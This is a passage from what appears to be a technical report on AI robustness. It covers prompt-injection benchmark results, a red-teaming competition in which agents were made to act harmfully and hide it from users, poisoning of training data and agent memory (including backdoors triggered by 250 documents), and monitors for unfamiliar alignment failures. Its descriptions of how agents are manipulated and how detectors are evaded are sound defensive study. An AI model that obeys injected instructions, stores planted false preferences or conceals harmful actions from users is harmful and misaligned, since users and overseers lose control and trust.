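| Computer use: 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 | 5.11% | 8 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 | 0.25% | 1 |
| Browser: 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% | 1 |
| | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |

Opus 5 resisted far more attempts than Opus 4.8 on all three kinds of task. But a good result on one kind of task doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Attempts against Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, succeeded 0.45% of the time on coding tasks but 29.7% of the time on browser tasks without safeguards.

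A persistent attacker can break many scenarios even when few attempts succeed. In coding, fewer than six attempts in 1,000 succeeded against Opus 5, yet the attacker broke 13 of the 40 scenarios. If all 40 had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would have broken about 27 at the same success rate.

Safeguards also help less against persistent attackers than against single attempts. For Opus 4.8 in coding, they cut successful attempts by 70% but broken scenarios by only 35%. In computer use, broken scenarios rose from seven to eight with safeguards on, because one of 200 attempts succeeded in a scenario where none had without them. Anthropic does not consider that increase meaningful.

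The safeguards in the browser test did much better. They combine a detector that inspects incoming material with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. None of the 129 scenarios was broken, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence. Each scenario also received only ten attempts, using attacks that professional testers had developed against the older Opus 4.7.

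### Which results can be compared

An attack success rate of zero may only mean that the attacker was too weak. In the original computer-use test, Opus 4.5 with thinking resisted all 200 attempts in every scenario. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger attacker, which succeeded against the same model in 28.0% of single attempts and at least once within 200 attempts in 78.6% of the scenarios.

The coding test changed in a similar way after Opus 4.6 scored zero. Gray Swan trained a new attacker against Opus 4.6 and other older models, and Anthropic warns against comparing the new results with those in earlier cards. The 7.03% for Opus 4.8 therefore does not show that the model is weaker than Opus 4.6. The browser results rose more, from 0.29% of attempts for Opus 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8, but the newer test used different scenarios and attacks by professionals.

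Anthropic has since retired the benchmark behind the early Opus 4.5 figures because its newer models had almost reached the best possible score. In the injection tests in the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, a classifier can pass a request to Opus 4.8 as a fallback. The results cover both models working together, so they aren't comparable with tests of a single model.

Results from different developers are even harder to compare. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. VentureBeat points out that this score can't be compared with Anthropic's browser figure, because the two differ in the tests, the attackers and whether a higher number is better.

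The benchmark that replaced the retired one tests several developers' models against the same 1,130 attacks. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, 5.5% against its Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic, which reported these results, tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some.

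An operator should look for the result that matches the agent's task and the safeguards it will have. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic's product safeguards don't come with the model when a company builds its own agent through the API. Such a company should use the figures measured without safeguards until it has tested its own safeguards.

Even a well-matched result may be too high or too low for a particular deployment. Anthropic's attackers can practise on the test scenarios and make many attempts, while an outsider usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every try. On the other hand, Anthropic reports that human researchers consistently do better than automated systems at finding new kinds of attack.

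### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made over 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies co-wrote the paper. An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user.

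The competitors succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3% of the total, with at least one success against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for Opus 4.5 was much lower than the 4.7% in the earlier test, but the competition counted everyone's failed experiments and required concealment, while the earlier test used attacks selected because they worked.

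Competitors kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate throughout the three weeks, which suggests that hundreds of people had not run out of successful attacks by the end. The constant rate is consistent with the Beta distribution, which describes the first success at each goal, because competitors could break the same scenario again in new ways.

The organisers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded against each of the others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had broken weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. One template worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models with little modification. An operator therefore can't assume that an attacker will start from scratch, because the attacker may already have an attack that works on other systems.

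Dziemian argues that even a 0.5% success rate is serious because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But that rate applies only to attacks, and most emails and web pages contain none, so an operator needs to estimate how many attacks will arrive as well as how many will succeed. Dziemian works for Gray Swan, which sells testing and monitoring tools, though the counts of attempts and successes don't depend on this argument.

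### What 6,000 failures can prove

Nobody obtained the secret in Irarrázaval's challenge. His assistant ran on Opus 4.6, with short instructions not to reveal credentials or follow commands in emails. Willison takes the result as a sign that developers' training against injection is working, but still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

Even when every attempt has failed, we can estimate an upper limit on the success rate. The highest success rate per attempt that leaves at least a 5% chance of n failures in a row is about 3/n. For 6,000 failures, this is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. At that rate, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts would still have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

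The limit also holds only if the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. Many of the 6,000 attempts may have been variations on the same idea, and one skilled attacker may have a much better chance than the average participant. All the attempts targeted the same secret in the same assistant, so they are weak evidence about other goals. Under the Beta distribution for Opus 4.5, about 7% of goals would remain unbroken after 6,000 attempts, and this goal could be one of them.

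### How a superhuman Go program lost

A clear example of a weakness that ordinary testing missed comes from KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go better than the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. They used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and their program won over 97% of its games with KataGo running at a superhuman setting.

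The attacking program played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it. It won against KataGo by steering the game into positions where KataGo made serious mistakes. The same strategy worked against other strong Go programs without further training, and a human expert learned to use it without a computer's help.

KataGo had played millions of games against itself in training, and its results against strong opponents did not reveal the problem. Those opponents were trying to play well, so they had no reason to reach the positions that exposed it. Average performance in ordinary use has the same limitation for any system, because it gives almost no weight to situations that only an attacker would create. However, the Go researchers could query KataGo's network freely while training their own program, which many attackers cannot do.

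KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from these attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: a different type of neural network and repeated rounds of training against new attackers. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but new attackers trained against each defended program won more than three-quarters of their games in the main tests, mostly by exploiting variations of the original weakness.

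Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it should be one of the easier places to build a robust system. An operator who retrains a system against known attacks should have testers search for new attacks on the updated version, with at least as much time and computing power as before. Replaying the old attacks shows only whether the system has learned to resist them.

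## Protecting the data the system learns from

An attacker can poison a system that learns from its inputs by sending it inputs that change how it treats later ones. Suppose a gang wants to charge stolen cards at a shop it controls. Instead of probing the fraud filter for amounts that get through, which would leave the filter unchanged, the gang could spend a month making small purchases there with its own cards. Nobody disputes those payments, so they enter the training data as genuine, and a later version of the filter treats the shop as safe. The operator can't undo this by blocking a single input, because the filter will pass stolen cards at the shop until someone finds the cause and retrains it.

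Attackers poison a system's data through the same feedback loops that amplify accidental errors, so the operator's map of those loops also shows where to defend. The best-known public case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users set out to make it offensive, and it was soon posting racist messages. Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Some of the worst posts were text that users had told Tay to repeat, so it isn't clear how much of its behaviour was learned.

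### How far false feedback moves an average

Suppose a website hides comments whose offensiveness score is above a threshold, on a scale from 0 to 100. Users say where they would put the threshold, and after each round the operator moves it a fraction η of the way towards the average answer:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η(average feedback − θ(t))

Honest users' answers average m. An attacker supplies a share a of the feedback and always asks for m + D. The threshold settles at the average of all the feedback, which is (1 − a)m + a(m + D) = m + aD. If the attacker supplies 2% of the feedback and asks for 50 points more than m, the threshold ends up 1 point too high.

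Each round closes a fraction η of the remaining gap, so the learning rate η affects only how fast the system reaches its resting point. Covering 90% of the distance takes 22 rounds at η = 0.1 and about 230 at η = 0.01. Slower learning gives the operator more time to notice the attack, but an attacker who keeps going eventually does the same damage.

The operator can also cap each account's weight. Suppose 4,900 honest accounts send two answers each per round, while an attacker sends 200 from a single account, which is 2% of the total. Counting at most two answers per account reduces the attacker's share to 0.02% and the shift to 0.01 points. But an attacker with 100 accounts can still reach a 2% share, and one with 1,225 accounts can reach 20% and cause a shift of 10 points.

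How well a cap protects the system therefore depends on the price of an account. If an account costs 10 cents, moving the threshold by one point costs the attacker $10. If each account needs its own phone number and costs $5, the same change costs $500. The cap also discards information from honest people who send a lot of useful feedback. A cap works better if the operator can recognise accounts that act together and apply one cap to the whole group.

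### Bounds for a detector that learns online

The operator might also ignore answers too far from the current threshold. If the limit is 50 points, the attacker asks for 50 points more than the current threshold, so the target moves with the threshold. The eventual shift is then aD/(1 − a) instead of aD. The difference is small when a is 2%, but when a is 50%, the shift is 50 points instead of 25.

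Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derived the same formula for a detector of unusual network traffic. The detector represents each request as a point and raises an alarm if that point is more than a radius r from the average of the points it has learned from. It learns from every point it accepts. The attacker wants it to accept a malicious request that is outside the radius, and can add traffic but can't alter stored data. Kloft and Laskov prove that the best strategy is to send points at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the malicious request. Each point moves the average a little closer to that request.

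The table shows how many radii the attacker can move the centre of a detector that starts with n = 1,000 points. In the first two rows, the attacker supplies all the new data.

| What the detector learns from | Largest shift after i attack points | Attack points to move one radius | Attack points to move three radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the data it has ever accepted | ln(1 + i/n) | About 1,720 | About 19,100 |
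| A fixed amount of data, with old points making way for new | i/n | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A fixed amount, with the attacker supplying a share ν of new data | ν/(1 − ν) on average, however large i is | Not possible if ν is below 50% | Not possible if ν is below 75% |

If a detector keeps all its data, an attacker must add a very large amount to move the centre far, but the detector also responds more and more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic, which defeats the purpose of updating it. Limiting the attacker's share of the data gives a stronger guarantee. With 5% of the data, the attacker can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii on average, even after years of trying. However, the share also depends on the amount of legitimate traffic, so an attacker who sends a steady stream has a larger share at night, when legitimate traffic drops.

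That figure assumes the detector continues to accept all honest traffic. In practice, a detector that has moved will reject some of it, which increases the attacker's share of the accepted data. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that restores a safe version and pauses learning if the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.5%, the bound for an attacker with 5% of the traffic is 0.058 radii.

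An attacker may need to shift the accepted region only slightly to get an exploit accepted. Kloft and Laskov tested the bounds on recorded web requests and 20 kinds of exploit that they had disguised as ordinary requests. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, so an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15% of the traffic to get them accepted. For one exploit, the formula gave a critical share of 15.2%, and in simulations the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

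### When a few examples are enough

These bounds hold because genuine data offset false examples in the average. Where genuine data on a subject are scarce, a few false examples can determine what the system learns about it.

SpamBayes is a filter that learns from emails marked as spam or legitimate. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of its training messages could make it useless. The attacker sends emails full of ordinary words, the user marks them as spam, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and the word "invoice" appears in 2 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones. Judging by that word alone, a message containing it is about 9% likely to be spam. After 100 attack emails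 containing the word, that rises to 83%. The same 100 emails can have this effect on thousands of other words.

Nelson and colleagues also described a focused attack that stops a victim from receiving one particular email. A later chapter, *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009), added an attack that gets spam into the inbox.

With language models, the attacker can choose a subject that the clean data don't cover at all. In a backdoor attack, poisoned examples teach the model to behave a certain way only when a trigger phrase appears. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training data. Each poisoned document contained normal text, the trigger, and then gibberish. The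 attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

A related experiment on fine-tuning is more relevant to operators who retrain on user data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The models behaved normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

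These results undermine the assumption that a large enough dataset makes an attacker harmless, but they don't show that 250 examples are always enough. The pretraining experiments used simple behaviours, and more complex ones may need more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally apply afterwards.

### False entries in an agent's memory

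A single document may be enough to compromise an agent with memory, because a false entry can affect every later session that retrieves it. For example, an email might claim that the user wants all invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the instruction as a preference may leak every invoice from then on.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how long such an attack lasts. They gave an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna a series of office, travel, banking or chat tasks. They added malicious text to a single tool result in the first session and made no new attacks in later sessions. A run counts as affected if the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session. The final column gives the results after another model rewrote the malicious text over several rounds to suit each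 memory system.

| Memory system | Runs in which the memory stored some of the text | Later sessions in which the agent retrieved it | Runs affected | Runs affected by optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 39% | 67% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 15% | 40% |

Four of the systems almost always stored the malicious text, so most of the difference between them arose after storage. A-MEM searches whole notes about past sessions, while Graphiti searches for relations between things. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the malicious text word for word, but its search results left the text out.

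An agent with a long history may be harder to poison. When its memory already contained about 50 ordinary conversations, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at most 5.3% of later tasks, whichever system it used. Even so, the agent carried out that goal at least once in 45% of the runs with Memora.

A false entry can also have no effect for months, until a related subject comes up. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) wrote documents designed to make an assistant save a false fact about its user. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved false preferences and beliefs in 99.8% of tests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 64.2%. For false facts meant to trigger actions, such as where to upload files, the rates were 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

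In later sessions, a separate model chose which memories to retrieve. It picked the false one 90% to 98% of the time when the user's request was related to it, but at most 18% of the time otherwise. A check with unrelated questions would therefore miss most of these false memories. Once the false memory was in the context of a related task, agents acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

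Pulipaka and colleagues also repeated a sample of the successful attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and each assistant saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. Because they had picked attacks that already worked, this shows that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

### Defences and their costs

A provenance record notes where each piece of data came from, when it arrived, which account sent it, and which training runs or memory entries used it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists provenance labels among the defences for both training data and memory, together with digitally signed datasets. A signature shows that nobody has altered the data since they were signed, but the data may have been false from the start. Provenance records don't block an attack by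 themselves, but without them the operator can't cap an account's influence or find everything a bad source contributed. The records take up storage and can conflict with privacy promises, since they link each example to a person. In an agent's memory, the label has to stay attached when entries are rewritten, or "a web page claims that the user prefers X" may turn into "the user prefers X".

Delayed admission means holding new data for a while before the system learns from them. Kloft and Laskov suggest collecting traffic for a period such as 24 hours, so that the operator can estimate the false-alarm rate before updating the detector. A longer delay gives complaints more time to arrive, but makes the system less up to date. The fraud filter's newest training example is already 45 days old at retraining. Two more weeks would make that example 59 days old at retraining and 89 days old just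 before the next one. In an agent's memory, a delay would be most annoying for what the user has just said, so it makes more sense to hold back entries from outside documents. Someone must also check the entries during the delay, because a dormant entry causes no complaints.

Nelson and colleagues' 2008 paper proposed a defence called RONI, short for "reject on negative impact". The operator keeps a trusted set of examples with verified labels that no attacker could have influenced. They train the filter with and without each new message and reject any message that worsens results on the trusted set. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, quotes a suggestion to adopt RONI against the less targeted attack, and adds that he already did something like it by intuition when training his filter by hand.

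RONI works better against the less targeted attack because a message that makes the filter associate thousands of ordinary words with spam does visible harm. A message aimed at one future email, or a backdoor whose trigger appears nowhere in the trusted set, may do no measurable harm. Training twice for every example takes little compute for a spam filter but far too much for a large language model, so the model's operator would have to test data in batches, perhaps one source at a time.

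Trusted sets also go out of date. After concept drift, training on honest new examples may lower the score on old ones, so the operator would reject the data the filter most needs. Refreshing the set takes a lot of work. If staff verify 100 randomly chosen payments a day, and 0.5% of payments are fraudulent, they will add only about 15 frauds a month. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that attackers can also poison evaluation benchmarks and monitoring logs, so the operator should keep the trusted set private and separate from the incoming data.

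Robust averaging limits the effect of extreme values. In the comment example, the operator could use the median of the answers instead of the mean. If honest answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an attacker with 2% of the feedback can move the median by only about 0.26 points, however extreme the false answers are. With 20%, the attacker can move it by 3.2 points, compared with 10 for the mean when D is 50. An attacker with more than half the feedback can put the median anywhere.

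The median needs about 57% more feedback than the mean to be equally precise, and it limits the influence of an honest minority just as it limits an attacker's. If 10% of users want the threshold 40 points lower because they have young children, the mean falls by 4 points but the median by only 1.4. The operator could offer those users a separate setting.

Keeping a separate memory for each user prevents one person's false entry from affecting everyone else. However, the agent then can't apply what it learned from one user to another, and colleagues on a shared project may each have to tell it the same things. Separation also doesn't protect a user whose own agent reads a malicious page. Pulipaka and colleagues used one reusable template across many documents, so an attacker could reach many separate memories with the same page.

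An operator can also try to keep false entries out when the agent writes to memory. Pulipaka and colleagues tested instructions, optimised by software to resist attacks, that told the agent not to form memories from outside material. With these instructions, Kimi-K2.6 saved false preferences and beliefs at a rate of 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the defence raised the rate to 64.6%. Adding simpler instructions and marking outside text as untrusted kept the rate under adapted attack to 3.0% for Kimi-K2.6, but it was still 56.4% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The operator therefore has to test such a defence on the exact model in use, against an attacker who knows about the defence.

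*MemPoison* (2026) reports that filters that inspect each entry as it arrives do much worse against anything subtler than a directly harmful entry. Yang and colleagues explain that some entries become harmful only in combination with others, or when a later event triggers them. Simple measures can still stop crude attacks. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that one earlier attack needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which removing duplicates would prevent.

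The agent could remember less as a defence. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that storing and retrieving a lot of material gives attackers more opportunities but also helps agents with long tasks. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent store facts from outside documents but require the user's confirmation before it stores anything that authorises an action, such as where to send files or money.

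### Removing poison from memory and from weights

An operator can delete a false entry from an agent's memory but must also find the later records that repeat it. In MemoryDojo, when the attack used optimised text, some later sessions retrieved poisoned content. In 37% to 63% of those sessions, depending on the memory system, at least some of that content came from entries created or altered after the original attack. The operator therefore has to check everything the agent wrote after reading the false entry. Restoring an earlier copy of the whole memory is quicker, but it also erases the legitimate entries made since.

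Some trained systems also allow exact deletion. A spam filter that stores word counts can subtract the words of a bad message, which returns the counts to what they would have been without it. A neural network has no separate record to subtract, because each training example slightly changes many weights, other examples change the same weights, and the effect of each update depends on earlier ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that later learning changes the same weights that encode safety training, so trying to remove one pattern may damage another.

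Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor, but slowly. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text, and how much the backdoor weakened depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data. They could not say which kinds of mixing made a backdoor last longer.

The dependable remedy is to return to a version from before the poisoning and retrain without the bad data. To do this, the operator needs a saved copy of that version, the training data, and a log of what went into each update, which the Oxford Martin post also recommends. If a developer releases an update every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, and discovers the poisoning after 30 days, it has 144 updates to replace.

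## Detecting inputs the system was not trained on

Most unfamiliar inputs are rare cases missing from the training data or new cases that arose after it was collected, rather than attacks. A model usually answers them anyway, often with high confidence, as Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) note in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. The operator therefore needs a separate check for out-of-distribution inputs.

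### Rare cases in a stable world

Suppose one payment in a million comes from a shop on a ship. At 100,000 payments a day, the fraud filter receives one about every ten days, and a test set of 50,000 payments has only a 5% chance of containing one. One rare kind of payment hardly matters by itself, but there may be many. If there were a thousand equally rare kinds, the filter would receive 100 such payments a day, while the test set would include only about 49 of the kinds, mostly with one payment each.

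The overall test score barely reflects errors on these cases. They make up 0.1% of payments, so a filter that got all of them wrong would lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. But if they were all frauds, they would make up a fifth of the 500 frauds that arrive each day. Enlarging the test set helps slowly, because testers would need about 3 million payments, or a month of traffic, for a 95% chance of including at least one from the ship's shop. One example wouldn't tell them how often the filter gets such payments wrong.

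### When the world changes

New kinds of input appear as the world changes. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) groups the causes in hospitals into changes in technology, in patients and setting, and in behaviour. A software update may alter the definition of a variable overnight. A city hospital that acquires rural practices gets different patients within weeks, while a new treatment may take years to spread. Slow changes are harder to notice because each week looks much like the last.

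The operator has to check both single inputs and the whole stream. One $3,000 sofa purchase isn't strange, but a rise from 50 a day to 500 is a clear shift. A payment from the ship's shop is strange but too rare to change any average.

### Scoring a single input

A common method measures how far an input is from the data the system knows. The operator describes each familiar input as a list of numbers z, then calculates the average μ of these lists and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which ones rise and fall together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new input is

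S(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Suppose the two numbers are the size of the payment and the usual size of payments at that merchant, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of 0.8. A payment at (2, 2) is large, but so are most payments at that merchant, and its score is 4.4. A payment at (2, −2) is just as large but was made at a merchant that usually takes small ones. Its score is 40, although both points are the same straight-line distance from the average.

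The operator then sets a threshold that only a small share of familiar inputs exceed. If the two numbers follow a bell curve, 1% of familiar payments score above 9.2, so a threshold of 9.2 would flag only the second payment. At this volume, it would also flag about 1,000 ordinary payments a day. If the detector catches 90 of the 100 unusual payments each day, only about 8% of its flags are right.

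For a neural network, z can be the model's internal representation of the input, a list of numbers it computes on the way to its answer. Another option is the model's own confidence, which requires no extra computation but fails when the model is confidently wrong. For text, the operator can use perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the words hard to predict. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that, for a family of models whose training data are public, perplexity closely tracked how rare a text's word sequences were in those data.

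### Which scores work

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. Barkley and colleagues fitted the Mahalanobis distance to representations from models of different sizes, without labels or further training. On two difficult image tests, the average AUROC rose from 71% with the smallest of three image models to 89% with the largest. On a test of requests to an assistant, it was 79% with BERT, an older language model, and 90% with Qwen3-4B.

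They also built a more elaborate detector, which uses a small trained network to judge whether a representation is typical. With small models, each detector did better on some tests. With the largest models, their average results differed by only about one percentage point, so an operator with a model that large can start with the simple distance detector.

That advice has limits. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested detectors on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on a very broad collection of text. The table gives the AUROC for three of the five unfamiliar sources and the average across all five. The last column gives the average share of familiar texts a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

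| Score | 4chan posts | Clinical text | Twitter posts | Average of five sources | Familiar texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 65% | 86% | 99% | 78% | 59% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 35% | 76% | 98% | 68% | 76% |
| AP-OOD | 88% | 86% | 99% | 87% | 56% |

AP-OOD, the method the paper proposes, learns how much weight to give each token's representation. It did best on average but still flagged more than half of familiar texts at that setting. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing on 4chan posts, which means it usually rated them as more familiar than the model's own training text. AP-OOD's developers produced these results, using a model far smaller than those in use today. The results still show that a detector can work almost perfectly on one unfamiliar source and fail on another.

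Operators of language models mostly care whether a detector catches new kinds of harmful behaviour. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this by leaving seven kinds of failure out of the training data, including extreme flattery, insecure code and lies about tool use. They trained a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe, and set every threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations raised an alarm.

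The guard model caught 91% of familiar unsafe conversations but only 39% of unfamiliar failures. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised detection of unfamiliar failures to 45%, and adding perplexity as well raised it to 46%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model with a detector did at least as well as a guard model 20 times larger without one. But no method caught more than 2% of the insecure code. Perplexity also did badly on lies about tool use, because a few odd tokens barely change the average over a long conversation.

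Feng and colleagues found that training the guard model on more kinds of failure helped it recognise some of the kinds left out of training, but made little difference for most of them. An operator can use the same method by removing one known kind of input from the reference data and counting how many examples of that kind the detector flags.

### Testing a whole stream

To find a shift in the stream, the operator compares a window of recent inputs with a reference sample. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested several ways to do this in *Failing Loudly*. The method that worked best in their tests runs both samples through the deployed classifier and compares the output probabilities. For the fraud filter, this means comparing two sets of fraud scores. The reference payments should be ones the filter wasn't trained on, since a model may score its training examples differently.

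The comparison uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible score, it calculates the share of payments at or below that score in each sample, and it takes the largest difference between the two shares. If both samples contain n payments and nothing has changed, that difference exceeds

1.36 × √(2/n)

only about 5% of the time. Suppose 2% of the reference payments score above 0.3 but 5% of this week's do, and the gap is no larger at any other score. The difference is 0.03. With 10,000 payments in each sample the limit is 0.019, so the test reports a shift. With 1,000 in each the limit is 0.061, and the test misses the same change. If the operator tests 20 features instead of one score, each test has to meet a stricter standard (0.25% instead of 5%), and the limit for 10,000 payments rises to 0.026.

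Rabanser and colleagues simulated ten kinds of shift on two sets of small images. The table shows how often their best method detected a shift, by the size of the shift and the number of new images.

| Size of shift | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

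Detection was also harder when the shift affected only part of the stream. When it affected 10% of the images, the method detected it 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% of the time with 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that scoring inputs individually may work better in such cases.

The length of the window determines how quickly the operator detects a change. One day after the furniture retailer joins, a 30-day window consists almost entirely of older payments, so the change is diluted about thirtyfold. A one-day window shows the change at full strength but holds fewer payments. The operator can run both.

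The reference period matters as much. If the operator compares each month with the one before, a slow drift may never cause an alarm. A gap that grows by 0.5 percentage points a month stays below the limit of 0.6 points for samples of 100,000, but it reaches 6 points in a year. A fixed reference from before release would catch this drift, but it may make every December look like a shift, so it helps to compare each December with the previous one too. Payments made close together also resemble each other more than the test assumes. Daily testing produces some false alarms even when nothing has changed, simply because the test is repeated so often.

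### Harmless alarms and silent failures

A large sample can reveal differences that don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the training and test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers usually treat as one random sample. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and the difference between the two sets of sixes would arise by chance less than once in a billion times. The shift did not harm the classifier. In another experiment, the training images showed objects from one side and the new images showed them from the other. The statistical test correctly detected a shift, but the classifier's accuracy stayed the same.

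Testing only the features that the model relies on can reduce harmless alarms. *McUDI* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) did this for models that predict failures of disks and computing jobs. It ranked the features by their contribution to the model's predictions and kept those above the average. Retraining only after an alarm gave similar accuracy to regular retraining, and experts had to label about 260,000 fewer disk records and 30,000 fewer job records. But the ranking comes from the old model, so the test ignores features that have only recently become useful.

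Rabanser and colleagues also propose a way to judge whether a shift is harmful. The operator trains a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, then has people label the inputs it scores as most likely to be new. If the deployed model does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, labelling 0.1% to 1% of the inputs was enough for a good estimate. Fraud investigators could check a few hundred payments this way without waiting 45 days for disputes, though some frauds are hard to recognise before the customer complains.

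The same approach works for single inputs. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, a language absent from the detector's reference data. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. After they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data, the share flagged fell to 7.6%, and the detector caught as many real failures as before. Unless someone checks such additions, an attacker could use them to make harmful inputs look familiar.

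Input tests can't detect concept drift if the inputs look the same. Suppose 10,000 payments a day follow a certain pattern and 0.5% of them are fraudulent. A gang learns to copy the pattern exactly and displaces some genuine payments, raising the fraudulent share to 2%. The filter now receives 150 more frauds a day, but every feature and score has the same distribution as before, and only the outcomes reveal the change. Changes in how common each label is can also be hard to detect. When Rabanser and colleagues removed images of one digit or object from the stream, their best method detected the change 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.

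### How models deteriorate over time

The best-known study of gradual decline, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), tested four standard types of model (a linear model, two kinds of decision-tree model and a neural network) on 32 datasets. For each of the 128 model-dataset pairs, the study simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation trained the model on one year of data, tested it on data from some later date, and divided its squared error at that date by its error at the time of training. The study reported that performance deteriorated over time in 91% of the pairs.

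Some models got worse slowly, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network's errors rose sharply after a year, while a linear model remained accurate. In some cases, the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew, so an operator who watched only the average would have missed the problem.

The 91% figure is a weak guide to other systems. Vela and colleagues do not state how large an increase in error counted as deterioration. Many of the datasets also cover the same subjects, with 15 on flight delays at American airports and 11 on share prices. All the models predict a number from tables of data, so the study provides little evidence about language models.

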